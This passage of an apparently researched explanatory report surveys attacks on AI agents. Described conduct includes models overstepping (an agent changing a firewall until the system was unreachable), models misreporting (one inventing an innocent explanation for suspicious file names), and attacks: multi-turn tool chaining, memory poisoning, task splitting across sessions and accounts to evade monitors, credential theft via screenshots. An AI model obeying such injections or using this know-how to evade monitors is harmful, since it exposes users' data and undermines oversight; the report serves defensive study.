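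The result was 483 cases in simulated banking, travel, office and other environments. The researchers tested them on agents running GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Mistral Small and Magistral Small, the newest of which date from June 2025. On average, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first turn and 91.2% by the third. The agents rarely recognised the request as malicious, and refusal rates were below 4%. Magistral Small had the lowest success rate, 77.8%, mainly because it sometimes was not capable of carrying out the attacker's task.

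The agents in these tests performed only the last step of each chain, so the 91.2% is not the chance that an agent will carry out a whole chain. The researchers supplied the earlier turns as a fabricated history in which the agent appeared to have already cooperated. They argue that a real attacker could do the same through a compromised account or software that accepts old message logs. That is plausible, but an attacker who can't forge the history has to get the agent to cooperate at every step. The attacker in these tests also knew the tools, the data and the starting state of the environment.

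On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single message aimed at the same final act. The history helped, but in most cases the attacker did not need it.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 with real file and browser tools, against an attacker who saw only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. The attack succeeded 35.5% of the time with a prepared chain and 12.5% when the attacker improvised, compared with 93.4% in the simulations. The tasks also differed, so the attacker's lack of knowledge may not explain the whole drop, but an outsider's chances are probably closer to the real-tool results.

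Instructions to the agent gave only temporary protection. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits over the whole conversation before each tool call. This cut the attack's first-turn success rate from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn the rate was back up to 86.7%. A defence called ToolShield, which gives the agent guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments, kept the third-turn rate to 78.1%.

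The attacks did 7 to 10 percentage points worse when the attacking model knew the exact wording of the defence. The model began to argue around the defence with academic or hypothetical framings, which gave the agent something to refuse. A more skilful attacker could have ignored the wording and kept to the original approach, so the result doesn't show that publishing a defence makes it stronger.

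### Attacks that unfold over many turns

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks, with 644 cases in 28 environments. Two of its five attack types come from a malicious user. In intent hijacking, the user escalates gradually, using personas and invented circumstances to persuade the agent to take on a harmful task. Tool chaining follows the approach of Li and colleagues but adapts the wording of each request to the agent's replies.

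The other three come from text in the environment. In objective drifting, planted text gradually changes what the agent is trying to achieve. For instance, a shopping agent whose user wants low prices reads product descriptions that nudge it towards a particular brand. Task injection adds a harmful task to the user's own, with made-up intermediate steps to make the two look related. Memory poisoning plants false information that the agent stores and uses later.

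The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Average | Tool chaining | Intent hijacking | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.5 | 96.3 | 78.1 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 94.1 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.5 | 90.4 | 53.3 | 86.6 | 67.4 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.2 | 94.6 | 59.8 | 21.5 | 73.7 | 51.3 |
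| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7 | 95.9 | 46.2 | 43.1 | 15.8 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9 | 73.3 | 27.2 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 38.8 |

Jiang and colleagues print 69.9% as the average for GPT-5.1, but its five results average 60.2%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection and most attempts to persuade it to do a harmful task (intent hijacking), but tool chaining worked on it 73.3% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that the model's safeguards respond to persuasion but have little to respond to when the task is split into harmless tool calls. The results fit this explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the attacker had up to 20 turns for tool chaining and only seven for intent hijacking.

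Spreading an injection over several turns raised its success rate much more against some models than others. Against GPT-5.1, a single planted message that told the agent to put the attacker's task first succeeded 2.1% of the time, while the staged version succeeded 21.5% of the time. The success rate rose only from 41.0% to 43.1% against Gemini 3 Flash and stayed at zero against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

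In the first phase of the memory tests, the attacker hid notes in emails, code comments and product listings, and the agent's memory system saved them as the user's preferences. In the second phase, the agent received a request that it would normally refuse or handle with care, and the saved notes supplied a false reason to go ahead. In one example, the notes suggested that the user routinely automated uploads. When the agent then had to post each line of a text file on social media, it posted a line that contained a social security number.

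This worked 38.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where no task injection had succeeded. By the time a planted note affects the agent's behaviour, the agent is reading it from its own memory, and the note may show no sign that an outsider wrote it.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single attacks carry over poorly to longer ones, but their own results are more mixed. A classifier that screened tool outputs for malicious instructions cut task injection from 93.1% to 6.9% on Qwen-3 and from 21.5% to 2.8% on GPT-5.1. It was much less effective against memory poisoning on GPT-5.1, cutting it only from 51.3% to 38.5%, perhaps because a false preference looks less like an instruction.

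### Tasks split across sessions

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested newer models on decomposition across sessions. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Agents carry them out using working copies of ordinary business software, such as a database, a code host and a file store.

GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The researchers gave the subtasks to the agent one at a time and cleared the conversation after each, to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. An attack counted as successful only if the environment ended up with every change the harmful task required.

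| Model | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Attack succeeded, whole task | Attack succeeded, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
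| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counted as refused if the model refused any of its subtasks. Even so, models that refused about nine in ten of the whole tasks refused fewer than half of the split ones. The results for Opus 5, Sol, GPT-5 and GLM-5.3 come from a single run and do not cover the newer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Opus 5 and Sol completed fewer split attacks than their makers' smaller models, partly because they refused more than twice as often. But refusals account for only a quarter of the failed attacks on Opus 5 and a third of those on Sol. In the rest, the agent tried and made mistakes, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Attacks that failed because of such mistakes may succeed as models improve.

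The researchers also ran three guard models, classifiers trained to recognise unsafe requests, on the 1,522 subtasks without context. On average, the guards labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign and flagged the other 46 or so. Even if each flagged subtask belonged to a different task and one flag were enough to stop an attack, the guards would have stopped fewer than a fifth of the attacks.

Attackers could avoid refusals by using a model without safety training, but that model may not be capable enough to do the task. A small Llama model with its refusals removed accepted all 253 whole tasks but completed none of them. Splitting a task into parts lets an attacker use the skills of a model that would refuse the whole task.

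### What real attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Kothamasu and colleagues, the attackers divided a cyberattack into phases and subtasks and ran them over many interactions. Li and colleagues cite the campaign as evidence that attackers already break their goals into innocent-looking pieces.

Hackers who mostly used closed commercial models accidentally exposed their prompt logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, recovered the logs and published its analysis on August 4, 2026. It found people splitting risky work across sessions and files, which it considers an effective way around the models' safeguards.

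Much of the time, attackers didn't need to split up their tasks. Talos names false claims of ownership as one of the most common methods, and saying that the user had permission was often enough. Other attackers said they were taking part in a security competition or an authorised search for bugs. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* therefore emphasises task-splitting more than Talos does. Nobody can tell from the logs how often any method works, because the logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed.

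Two of the cases show how concessions build up. One inexperienced user asked for a tool to stress-test his own network, and the model gave him a basic version. It began to object only as he asked for changes that made it plain he wanted to flood other people's systems with traffic from nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

In the other case, a model helping with a bulk-mail operation called it "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed the recipients were his own former customers. The model accepted this without evidence, withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

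The clearest case of decomposition is Hephaestus, an attack toolkit analysed by the security company Oasis. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the toolkit's operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents with different roles, so that none was given the full objective. According to Talos, the operators also described the tasks in neutral terms to avoid refusals.

Okta, an identity management company, demonstrated how small concessions can expose a credential. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe an April test of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They assumed that the owner controlled the agent through the messaging service Telegram and had given it full access to a computer, including the computer's store of secrets. They also assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account.

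The attacker asked the agent to retrieve an access token but to keep it out of the chat for safety. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token on the computer's screen, where the attacker couldn't see it. The attacker then reset the agent, which wiped its memory of what was on the screen, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent a screenshot that showed the token.

Displaying a token to its owner is reasonable, and so is sending the owner a picture of the desktop. The agent had to remember the first request to judge the second, and the attacker controlled that memory. Because an agent can't reveal a secret it never had, Kirk and Daly recommend limiting what agents can access.

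The test is a demonstration and gives no success rate. In another of their tests, the agent sent a token straight to the chat and only then warned that this was unsafe, so attackers may not need even this much splitting. Kirk nonetheless said in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that attackers who want to trick agents need to work "long and slow".

### How the odds multiply

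Suppose an attack needs five steps, and the agent complies with each 60% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, all five succeed with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If the attacker can try each step up to three times, which adds at most ten tries in total, all three tries at a step fail with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The attacker then gets past each step 93.6% of the time, and the chance of completing the chain rises to 0.936⁵, or 72%.

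A model may succeed at individual steps more often than at the whole attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 48.2% of the attacks in DecompBench, which were split into an average of six subtasks each. If the subtasks were independent and equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 89% on each one, since 0.89⁶ is roughly 0.5.

As with repeated injections, retries usually help less than the formula suggests, because some cases are more vulnerable than others. In the STAC tests, the first turn succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 87.4% of cases. At least one of three independent tries at that rate would succeed 99.8% of the time, but the actual success rate after three turns was 93.4%, even though the attacker adjusted its approach each time. If retries never helped, the five-step chain's success rate would stay at 7.8%.

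A failed attempt can also make the next one harder. Kirk and Daly found that agents running on Claude often became suspicious after repeated attempts and stayed that way for the rest of the chat. A new session removes this suspicion, which gives attackers another reason to split their work across sessions.

Dependence between steps, however, helps the attacker. If a false claim of ownership works at the first step, it may also work at the other four. In the extreme case, all five steps succeed or fail together, and the chain works 60% of the time with only one try at each step.

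Each failed try also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. Suppose a monitor or a person catches 10% of failed tries and ends the attack. A try then fails unnoticed with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the attacker completes a step within three tries with probability 0.6 × (1 + 0.36 + 0.36²), or 89.4%. The chance of completing all five steps falls from 72% to 57%. If the defender catches half of the failed tries, that chance falls to 23%.

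A defender can therefore do a lot of good without catching every attempt, provided that failed attempts look unusual, but many don't. Most of the failures in DecompBench were mistakes, such as malformed commands, that agents also make in legitimate tasks.

### Monitors that judge the whole sequence

A sequence monitor is a separate model that reads a conversation as it grows and judges the steps together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 harmful tasks, including agent tasks, image requests and questions. Each task has a version split into benign-looking parts. These split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

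The monitor in that study is a small, cheap language model with a carefully written prompt. After each new request, it assesses everything the user has asked for so far. It stopped 93% of the attacks, more than the guard model Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's o3-mini, and cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The researchers, who call the defence "surprisingly easy", report that it stayed robust when they mixed unrelated tasks into the attacks and used automated methods to look for ways past the monitor.

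A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything catches every attack, so Pramod and colleagues measured both. They took 582 harmful and 583 benign task sequences from DecomposedHarm and had a language model, Gemma 4, write the agent's side of each conversation and simulate its tools. They also built conversations with prompt injections from AgentDojo, the office-task benchmark. Each monitor scored suspicion from 1 to 10, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that at most 10% of benign conversations triggered an alarm.

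The table shows results for four monitors running on Gemma 4. The "flagged in time" column counts only first alarms that came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attack was complete.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged in time | Injections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation, for the combined intent of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold |
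| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Passages that another model extracts from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

The monitor that judged the combined intent of the tasks did very well on split tasks but little better than chance on injections, where its lowest possible false-alarm rate was 63%. A monitor that judged the agent's actions in the context of the whole conversation did well on both. An action such as sending private data to a stranger is suspicious whether a user or a planted email prompted it.

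A monitor that saw only the agent's current message flagged 78.4% of split tasks. Many of these tasks were imperfectly split, so the result does not necessarily contradict the claim that single checks miss decomposition. Pramod and colleagues found that the agent often took a plainly harmful action several requests before the one that completed the goal. The single-message monitor also read what the agent said and did, which can reveal more than the user's request. A monitor that read the whole conversation caught most of the tasks that the single-message monitor missed.

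Most of the alarms outside the time window were too early. They often came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The researchers inspected 21 of these early alarms, and one came before anything harmful had appeared. An early alarm can still stop the attack, but a reviewer may find nothing wrong and let the conversation continue.

The monitors also flagged conversations in which no harm occurred. In one test, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations when run on most of the models tested as monitors.

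Even a 10% false-alarm rate may be too high, because attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 conversations, a monitor that catches 94% of attacks would flag 94 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate conversations. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A company could send flagged conversations to a slower and more accurate check, but it couldn't reasonably block them all.

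Monitoring takes more computation as a conversation gets longer. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each of 70 messages reads 70 × 71 / 2 = 2,485 messages, while one that reads each message once reads only 70. Storing earlier calculations can save some of this work, but long agent sessions will still take much more computation to monitor than short chats.

These detection rates come from attacks that did not adapt to the monitor. Gemma 4 wrote every conversation, and Pramod and colleagues say that a good score is not evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary. Li and colleagues make a similar point about MAGE, a monitor that reportedly cut the success of STAC attacks sharply. That test replayed fixed attack chains, and nobody has yet tested MAGE against an attacker that plans around it.

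### When no monitor sees every session

A sequence monitor can check only the requests it receives. Kothamasu and colleagues describe a defence that stores each user's most recent requests and checks them together, which would cover several sessions on one account. An attacker can get around it by splitting the requests across accounts, or across models from different companies so that no company has the whole sequence. Talos saw one attacker switch to an uncensored model after a commercial one refused, and the uncensored model completed the task.

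Longer records are not always enough to detect an attack, even when one monitor sees everything. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed it. The one that caught it kept a running account of suspicious signs.

The separate sessions of an attack may still act on the same systems. In DecompBench, every subtask changes the same database or file store, whose owner can see all the changes even if no AI company sees all the requests. Li and colleagues suggest comparing the state of a system before and after an action, and asking a person to confirm destructive actions. In the patent example, such a comparison would show that the last copy of a document was about to be lost.

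Such a comparison is less useful against theft, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. It is useless when the attacker owns the system, as the man with the Android TVs presumably did while the model was building his tool. In that case, the AI company's records of separate sessions may be the only evidence until the attack begins.

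## The stages of an attack chain

In August 2025, researchers showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that a Google Calendar invitation could make Google Assistant secretly stream video of its user. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Assistant read the invitation's title, which contained instructions to wait for a later message from the user and then open a Zoom call.

Brodt and colleagues use it to illustrate the "promptware kill chain", a model that divides attacks on language-model applications into seven stages. They adapted it from the Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe intrusions into computer networks.

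### The seven stages

| Stage | What the attacker has before it | What the attacker has after it | Can the attacker skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A way to put text where the application will read it | Text in the model's context | No |
| Privilege escalation | Instructions that the model may refuse | A model that carries them out | Yes, if the model would do as asked anyway |
| Reconnaissance | Influence over a model in an unfamiliar application | Knowledge of its files, tools and connections | Yes, if the attacker prepared for a known product |
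| Persistence | Influence that ends with the session | Text that comes back in later sessions | Yes, but command and control depends on it |
| Command and control | Instructions fixed at the time of the injection | A channel for sending new instructions | Yes |
| Lateral movement | Influence over one agent, application or user | Influence over others | Yes, if the first one has what the attacker wants |
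| Actions on objective | Access | Stolen data, money, control of a device or a running program | No, or the attack achieves nothing |

The invitation attack went through five of these stages. The invitation gave the attacker initial access, and its wording made the model take on a new role in which it opened links. The attack persisted because the text stayed in the calendar, where Assistant could find it again. Starting Zoom from Assistant was lateral movement, and the video was the objective. The researchers did not need reconnaissance because they knew which product they were attacking, and they did not set up a channel for sending new instructions.

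Reconnaissance comes later in a prompt injection attack than in a conventional intrusion, where attackers usually study the target before they break in. An attacker who plants text on a web page may never have seen the application that ends up reading it. But the model in that application already has a list of its tools and can often see the user's files, so the attacker can use the text to instruct the model to check what is available and choose the next step.

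Command and control requires a lasting foothold and an application that fetches text from the internet. In October 2024, a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it check a GitHub page for new orders at the start of each conversation. He could then change ChatGPT's orders by editing the page.

One event can cover several stages, as a single calendar title did. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks injections down into components such as delivery and wording. It treats the kill chain as an "operational view" and matches each stage to one or more components, and a component can appear in more than one stage.

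The number of stages is also a choice. When Brodt and colleagues first released their paper in mid-January 2026, the model had five. It had no reconnaissance stage, and command and control was part of persistence. Under that version, the ChatGPT attack has four stages instead of five.

### What 36 incidents can tell

Brodt and colleagues applied the seven-stage model to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many stages each attack went through.

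| Period | Incidents | Two stages | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

No attack from 2023 reached four stages, while 15 of the 21 in the latest period did. No attack in any period had more than five. According to the paper's abstract, "at least twenty-one" attacks had four or more stages, but the table adds up to 22. The text mentions only two five-stage attacks in 2024, while the table shows three, which may explain the difference.

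Most of the growth comes from persistence and lateral movement, neither of which appeared in the 2023 attacks. In the latest period, 12 of the 21 attacks persisted and eight spread to another agent, application or user. Reconnaissance appears once in the whole collection, and command and control through prompts appears twice.

Some of the classifications are generous. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as persistent because the email stayed in a mailbox that Copilot searched. It also counts as privilege escalation because Copilot automatically mixed retrieved mail into its context, but that describes how the text reached the model, which seems more like initial access. GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, counts as privilege escalation for much the same reason. Without privilege escalation, both attacks have three stages instead of four.

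A bigger problem is that most of the collection consists of researchers' demonstrations. If a researcher tries an attack on 50 products and it works on one, the published record may contain only the success. Researchers also have reasons to publish attacks that go further than earlier ones. The trend shows that long chains became possible against real products, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely it is to face one, or to determine whether criminals use chains that long.

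To test whether an auditing system would stop multi-step attacks, *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) selected 256 candidate attacks on each of two agents and kept the 479 whose success was confirmed in a final review. The paper acknowledges that this collection shows such attacks are feasible for the tasks tested, but not how often they succeed.

### When the attacker's code runs

The number of stages does not measure an attack's severity either. In one of the 36 incidents, a web page caused the coding agent Devin to download and run a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Brodt and colleagues count three stages in this attack. The calendar attack has five, but it gave the attacker only a video stream.

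The count for Devin is low because Brodt and colleagues include command and control in the chain only when the attacker sends new instructions through prompts. The program on Devin's machine received its instructions over an ordinary network connection, with no language model involved. Brodt and colleagues treat running the attacker's code as an objective, and note that it may start a new, conventional kill chain.

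The point where the code runs is a sensible place to draw the line. Until then, every step depends on the model following the attacker's instructions, and it may refuse, misinterpret them or make a mistake. Afterwards, the attacker has a program that does the same thing every time. A classifier that reads the agent's messages can't detect what the program does, and better model training can't stop it once it is running, so only limits on the machine and its network connections still apply.

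Coding agents run commands as part of their work, so an attacker may need only one approved tool call to run a malicious script at the start of the attack chain.

An attack that has moved from text to code can move back to text. A program on the agent's machine can plant new injections by editing the notes and project files that the agent reads. This may be useful to the attacker if the agent has permissions that the program lacks, such as access to the user's mail through a separate service. Deleting the program does not necessarily remove the injections it planted.

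### Whether a jailbreak escalates privileges

A jailbreak changes which actions a model will attempt, but not which ones the system permits. Brodt and colleagues compare it to an attacker's move from a standard user account to an administrator's, but that move adds permissions. A jailbroken mail assistant can delete messages only if its account already had permission to delete them.

The comparison makes more sense from the attacker's side. Attackers can't use the account's permissions while the model refuses, so overcoming the refusal does increase what they can do. But the name can lead a defender to the wrong fix. Cutting the account's permissions limits an attacker even if the model agrees to everything, whereas training the model to refuse more often leaves those permissions unchanged.

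Damianakis and Psounis compared the kill chain with their own taxonomy of injections and found that many of the techniques listed under privilege escalation, such as role-play and telling the model to override its instructions, are ways of wording an injection. They placed persistence, lateral movement and most of the other stages outside the taxonomy because those stages describe how an attack proceeds. On this view, the first two stages often consist of a single text meant to get the model to read and obey it.

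A rival model keeps willingness and permission apart. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, follow the agent's own operation through five stages instead of following the attacker:

| Stage | What the agent does | Examples of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Loads its settings and plugins | Malicious plugins, unsafe settings |
| Input | Takes in requests and outside content | Prompt injection, malicious files |
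| Inference | Reasons, using its memory | False memories, gradual loss of the original aim |
| Decision | Chooses tools and plans its actions | A replaced goal, bypassed safety rules |
| Execution | Carries out the actions | Privilege escalation, data theft, lateral movement |

A jailbreak, which bypasses the agent's safety rules, belongs to the decision stage here. Privilege escalation belongs to the execution stage. For example, a badly configured sandbox can let a restricted session use sensitive tools on the machine outside it. According to Deng and colleagues, checks on the agent's plan address jailbreaks, while limits on what the agent can execute address privilege escalation.

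The lifecycle model also covers failures that a kill chain leaves out. A malicious plugin can do damage before the agent reads any prompt. Deng and colleagues cite an audit in which about 26% of community-contributed agent tools contained vulnerabilities. They also describe a case with no attacker. A user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check, and the agent made a series of calls that each looked reasonable given the one before, changing the firewall and restarting services until nobody could reach the system.

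The model does not show how far an attacker has progressed. It groups stealing a file, gaining higher permissions and moving to another machine under execution, although an attacker may need to do them in a particular order over several days. The model is more useful for deciding where to place defences in one agent than for describing how an attack moves through a company.

Deng and colleagues include a grid of threats and defence layers that is easy to misread because it marks prompt injection as covered by the input layer alone. Sandboxing and network limits, which belong to the execution layer, reduce the harm from an injection that gets through, but the grid lists them separately as defences against data theft. The grid shows what each layer is designed to do, and the paper does not measure how well the layers do it.

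### Where each model stops an injection

A test that reports only whether an attack succeeded can't show which step stopped a failed one. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique string in each injection and followed it through a simple system of agents. In the main test of how injections spread between agents, one agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to a shared memory. A second agent read the summary and sent a report. The injection was an instruction to send an additional report to an outside address.

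Wang recorded whether the string appeared in a tool result ("exposed"), in what the first agent wrote to memory ("persisted"), in what the second agent read ("relayed"), and in an outgoing message ("executed"). The text-based tests ran in March 2026 on five models, none of which was its maker's best at the time.

The string reached the outgoing message in all eight runs with GPT-4o-mini and all eight with DeepSeek Chat. With GPT-5-mini, it entered the memory in three of 20 runs and reached the outgoing message in all three. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never entered the memory in 40 runs, so the second agent had nothing to follow.

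The next table includes the other ways in. It gives the number of successful attacks out of the number of runs, without added defences.

| How the injection arrived | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a web page that one agent summarised for another | 8/8 | 8/8 | 3/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| In a tool's result | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
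| In memory, before the session began | 12/12 | 0/24 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| As a request to raise the agent's privileges first | 0/28 | 1/28 | 1/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

DeepSeek resisted every attack delivered through memory but none delivered through tool results, so a test limited to either route would have misrepresented its resistance. Wang suggests that the model gives more weight to live tool results than to stored records, but an external test can't confirm that.

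The attack in the last row is the study's closest example of privilege escalation in the ordinary sense, since the injected text instructed the agent to call a tool that would raise its permissions. It almost never worked. Wang attributes this to the text being obviously hostile rather than to any real resistance, so the result is weak evidence of how well a subtler request would work.

In a revised version of the paper, Wang and Zhang (2026) conclude that Claude's protection works when Claude writes to memory but not when it reads from it. In tests with PDF files, nothing harmful entered the memory when Claude Haiku was the first agent. When GPT-4o-mini was the first agent and Haiku the second, the attack succeeded 67% of the time.

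That 67% is two runs out of three, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 94%. The study's other results also fit the explanation poorly. Haiku resisted in all 20 runs where the injection was already in memory, and in all 20 where it came straight from a tool, with no summary to write in between. Something about the PDF tests may explain the difference, such as how GPT-4o-mini worded what it passed on. Wang and Zhang call the result a hypothesis for a larger test, but still recommend that companies put a resistant model wherever one agent writes for another. The recommendation is reasonable if the resistant model is good enough at the job, but three runs are weak evidence for it.

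The method can also miss contaminated memories because it tracks a string and not its influence. If a model drops the string from its summary but keeps a false claim from the page, the test records the memory as clean. The false preferences that Jiang and colleagues planted in agents' memories would be hard to follow this way.

Wang also added three defences, separately and together, to the two most vulnerable models. None stopped any attack in the web-page and tool-result tests, which had eight runs for each combination. One defence, for example, examined the agents' outgoing queries, but the injections arrived in the results. Another checked what agents wrote to memory. It stopped every PDF attack in the later tests but none of the attacks passed on from a web page. The paper's explanation is that an attacker can plant text in memory before the session starts, but this doesn't account for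 the result.

Models also differ in how soon they act on an injection. GPT-4o-mini usually did so in its next step, while DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's whole task first and sent the attacker's report up to 12 steps later. In both cases the user could still get the report she had asked for, so checking that the task was done would not have revealed the attack.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) proposes a more precise way to measure how likely an agent is to obey injected text once exposed to it. The method replays an agent's run up to the step where the injected text first enters the context, then lets the agent continue from that point several times. The share of continuations in which the agent obeys is the estimate. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

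Even "executed" can be hard to define. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a run in which the agent accepted a false requirement to verify its cloud credentials, copied them into a project file and then went back to its task. In another run, a language-model judge classified the agent as compromised because its commands closely followed the injection's framing, but an automatic check found no changed credentials, attacker code or leaked files. Whether that attack succeeded depends on whether the test measures the agent's behaviour or the damage.

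### What an attacker can reach

Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that initial access will happen and to break the chain later. Their seven stages don't show which link to break in a particular company, so a defender also needs a map of what each part of the system can control.

A fictional software company has an agent that fixes bugs. The agent reads issues that anyone can post and runs commands on a build machine, where the company compiles and tests its software. The machine automatically receives a cloud role, an identity with a set of permissions in the company's cloud account. That role can read a secret store, and one of the secrets lets its holder publish releases to customers.

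These facts form a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links:

public issue → agent → build machine → cloud role → secret store → releases

A link from X to Y means that someone who controls X can use the system's existing permissions to control Y, or to read it if Y is a data store. Let R(s) be the set of nodes reachable from a node s by following links. If an attacker controls the text of a public issue, the compromise to plan for is R(public issue), which here contains every node, including the software that customers install.

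None of the permissions looks alarming alone. The build machine may need its role to fetch test data, and whoever let the role read the secret store may not have known about the agent. The permissions are dangerous because together they form an attack path that nobody approved as a whole.

Removing one link protects everything beyond it, provided that no other route leads there:

| Link removed | What the attacker can still reach | What the change costs |
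|---|---|---|
| Public issue → agent | The issue | The agent can't read strangers' bug reports |
| Agent → build machine | The issue and the agent | The agent can't run tests on that machine |
| Build machine → cloud role | The above and the build machine | Jobs on that machine lose access to the cloud |
| Cloud role → secret store | The above and the cloud role | Jobs that need a secret must get it another way |
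| Secret store → releases | The above and the other secrets | The company must keep the publishing secret elsewhere |

Cutting the chain earlier protects more but also tends to make the agent less useful. The best link to cut is the earliest one that the agent's legitimate work doesn't need. If the agent only has to compile code and run tests, the company could give it a separate machine with no cloud role. An attacker who hijacked the agent could still damage that machine and tamper with the proposed fix, but couldn't reach the secrets.

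A defender can easily overlook a second route. Suppose an old build left a copy of the publishing secret on the build machine. The graph then has a direct link from the build machine to the releases, so cutting off the secret store no longer protects them. The smallest number of links a defender must cut to separate two nodes equals the largest number of routes between them that share no link (Menger's theorem). Both routes here depend on the agent's access to the build machine, so cutting that link would still be enough.

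In the simple graph, any one route to a node is enough, but some actions require two things together. If publishing a release requires both the secret and approval from a person whose account the agent can't use, an attacker with only the secret can't publish. A defender would have to draw publishing as a node that the attacker can reach only with both.

The graph also leaves out how likely each step is, so it shows the worst case. Training a model to resist injections makes the first link harder to cross, as the odds for chains of small concessions showed, but doesn't remove it from the graph. Removing the cloud role does remove a link, no matter how persuasive the attacker is.

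An attack along this whole path might have only three of Brodt and colleagues' stages. The script in the bug report gives initial access, the move into the cloud is lateral movement, and publishing a tampered release is the objective. The attack needs no jailbreak, because running a reporter's script is a normal part of fixing bugs, and it needs no persistence if it finishes in one session.

Once an attack has begun, the response depends on what the attacker has already done. If he has copied the publishing secret to his own computer, he no longer needs the path. Cutting the link to the secret store then protects only what he hasn't taken, so the company also has to revoke the stolen secret and issue a new one.

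## How a hijacked agent reaches credentials

The fictional company gave the cloud role to its build machine, not to its bug-fixing agent, but any program running on that machine could use the role, including a command chosen by the agent. Security engineers call this ambient authority. A program gets its access from where it runs or whose account it runs under, and doesn't have to present a permission for each request.

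### Ambient authority

When a model requests a command, the harness starts a new program to run it. By default, that program runs under the harness's user account and receives a copy of its environment variables, which are named settings that often include keys. If a developer started the agent from her own terminal, the command can open every file she can open and use every command-line tool she has logged in to. On a cloud machine, it can usually also use the machine's role.

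The operating system checks which account the program runs under, and the cloud provider checks which role or token comes with a request. Neither check shows whether the agent issued the command because the developer asked for it or because of a sentence in a stranger's bug report.

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file through ambient authority, and Hardy proposed capabilities as the remedy. Most tools that coding agents use still rely on ambient authority because it is convenient. A developer who publishes software every day doesn't want to supply a key each time, so the publishing tool finds the key by itself, whether the developer or an agent runs it.

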